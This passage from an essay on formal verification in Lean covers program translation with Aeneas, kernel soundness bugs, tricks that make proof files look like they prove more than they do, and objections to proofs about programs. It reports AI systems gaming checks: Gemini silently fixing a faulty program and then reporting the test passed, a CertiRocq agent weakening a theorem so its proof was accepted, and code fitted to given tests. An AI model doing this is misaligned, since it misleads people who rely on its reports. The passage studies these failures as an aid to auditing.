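Aeneas is a translator of this kind from Rust to Lean. A companion tool, Charon, first simplifies the Rust compiler's own intermediate code. Like Verus, Aeneas relies on Rust's restrictions on changing memory, which let it replace such changes with ordinary return values. In simplified form:

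```
Rust    fn bump(x: &mut u32) { *x = *x + 1 }
Lean    bump x = if x + 1 < 2³² then ok (x + 1) else fail
```

The Rust function changes x in place, while the Lean function returns the new value. The possible overflow appears in the translation, so a proof that bump succeeds has to rule it out.

Aeneas can't translate all Rust code. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* lists calls to outside libraries and some generic functions among the gaps the company's engineers encountered. In such cases they rewrote the function's mathematical core in simpler Rust and translated that. They describe the new function as equivalent to the original, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that equivalence, so the theorem is again about a model. An auditor should therefore ask whether the translated function is the one that runs.

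Differential testing is an easy way to check any executable model. It runs both the model and the program on the same inputs and compares the results. It can't prove that the model and the program are equivalent, but it would expose the error in ZooKeeper's votes as soon as a test included a server that changed its vote.

### When the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the fault. When a user defines a nested data type, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees, the kernel generates a helper type. If the definition had a parameter that its fields never used, that parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked the term given for it. Kumar's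 file put an invalid term there and used it to prove False, from which any statement follows.

Ordinary definitions could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean checks them before the kernel does. Kumar's file bypassed that part and sent the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, and the release notes (Lean, 2026) show a corrected version the same day.

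The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but the file also exploited a different bug in a week-old version of nanoda. Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He favours smaller kernels that leave features such as nested types to code outside them.

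Events in August weakened his point about independent checkers but did not refute it. OpenAI's models helped find more bugs in Lean's kernel. According to Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.33.1, nanoda rejected both false proofs based on one of these bugs but accepted a false proof based on another. A second checker therefore helps, but two programs that implement the same rules can share a mistake.

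A stronger remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote in Lean under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Its correctness proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent. This guarantee still relies on the official kernel, which checked the proof, and on Lean's compiler and runtime, where lean-zip's overflow was. To reduce the risk from the compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to affect both checkers.

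Kernel bugs are probably not the main danger for most users. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to.

### Proof files that mislead

A proof checker can work correctly and still accept a file that proves less than it appears to. The Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) proposes four questions about any Lean project, especially one that AI wrote. Does the formal statement match the claim made in words? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

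Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives small examples. Each of the following files appears to prove 2 + 2 = 5, and Lean's build command accepts them all:

| Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Declare 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | The list of axioms |
| Leave the proof open with `sorry` | A warning, and the list of axioms |
| Switch off the kernel's check | Running the stored proof through a checker |
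| Redefine + so that it adds 1 too many | Reading the definitions |
| Use a number system with only one number | Reading the statement |

The theorems in the last two files are true, because 4 and 5 are equal in a system with only one number, so no checker rejects the files.

The list of axioms also shows whether a proof relies on running compiled code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. For one unusual input, Lean's logic defines the result as the empty string, but the compiled function returned the whole string. Security researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The command `#print axioms` showed that the proof used an extra axiom for the compiled code.

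Lean's *Comparator* automates much of this work. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox. It then checks that the proof establishes the same statement, using the same definitions and only permitted axioms. This check would catch a redefined +. The Lean reference manual recommends Comparator for proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

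Comparator can't check whether the user's own statement is right. The Xena Project gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that states aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Program specifications can be wrong in the same way, as the section on writing programs with proofs showed.

Claims in words often go further than the formal statement. Of 290 OpenAI mathematics results published with Lean code, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own AI-written website. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved and had to be corrected. Two files also failed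 to compile with the latest version of Lean.

Auditing a large proof can take a lot of computing power. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that he compiled all 175,187 modules of the AI-written proof, confirmed that its five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran independent checkers on the proof. He also listed the checks that were still running, so readers could see what remained open.

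### Objections to proofs about programs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it, use the result and find mistakes as they do so. They argued that this process never starts for proofs about programs, because those proofs are so long and dull that nobody reads them.

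They were right that few people would read such proofs. Nobody is likely to read the 6.5 million lines of proof about libsignal. But a kernel checks each step more reliably than a human reader, so people no longer need to check the steps, though they still need to check the definitions and the theorem statement. In November 2026 an AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

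In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a mathematician says he believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know that they are true until he has studied them himself. This is a serious limitation for mathematicians who want to understand a result, but someone who compresses files only needs the program to work. Reading the accompanying paper may not help the mathematicians, because Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that an AI-written Lean proof can differ from the argument in words.

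Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, objected that a proof shows only what follows from its axioms. Only observation can show whether a physical machine obeys those axioms, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do. This is correct. For example, an attack called Rowhammer reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits change in a neighbouring row, and none of the semantics in the earlier sections has a rule for that.

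Engineers also calculate what a bridge can carry from measured properties of steel, and the calculation is useful even though steel can have flaws. Few of the faults found in verified systems so far have had physical causes. Axon's problem with register x18 came from an operating system's rule, and lean-zip's overflow came from ordinary arithmetic in C++. Proofs could cover both, so for most software they can still be extended well before they reach Fetzer's limit.

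Quinn and Hippel (2026) argue in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* that formal proof won't necessarily protect people from careless AI work, because formal code can be careless too. A definition may make a theorem trivial, or a formal model of the program may leave out the bug by simplifying. They gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program first, then reported that the test had passed.

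Asking the five questions would expose this trick, since the test was about a different program from the one supplied. But a "verified" label may discourage people from asking them. Quinn and Hippel work on proof tools themselves and expect progress from better ways of checking specifications and from more secure proof checkers.

### Proof for code that nobody reads

De Moura argues that code review and testing, the alternatives to proof, are getting worse. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review, and AI now produces code much faster than people can review it. An AI system can fit its code to the tests it is given, as happened with Carlini's C compiler, and an attacker who knows the tests can plant a bug that they miss. A proof, by contrast, covers every input, no matter who wrote the code.

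He also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true only while the statement stays fixed. The agent in the CertiRocq project got its proof accepted by weakening the theorem. The claim is much closer to the truth with a stored statement and a tool such as Comparator.

The strongest practical argument against formal verification used to be the labor it required. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that the seL4 kernel needed 23 lines of proof for every line of C. He predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream, and projects such as lean-zip suggest that proving is becoming much less laborious. Writing and reading specifications has not become easier to the same extent.

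De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. An AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. People have to read only the slow program, which they can also run. The method works well for sorting or compression, where a simple version is short. For a program whose requirements consist of hundreds of separate decisions, such as a payroll system, the simple version may be nearly as long as the real one, and somebody would still have to read all of it.
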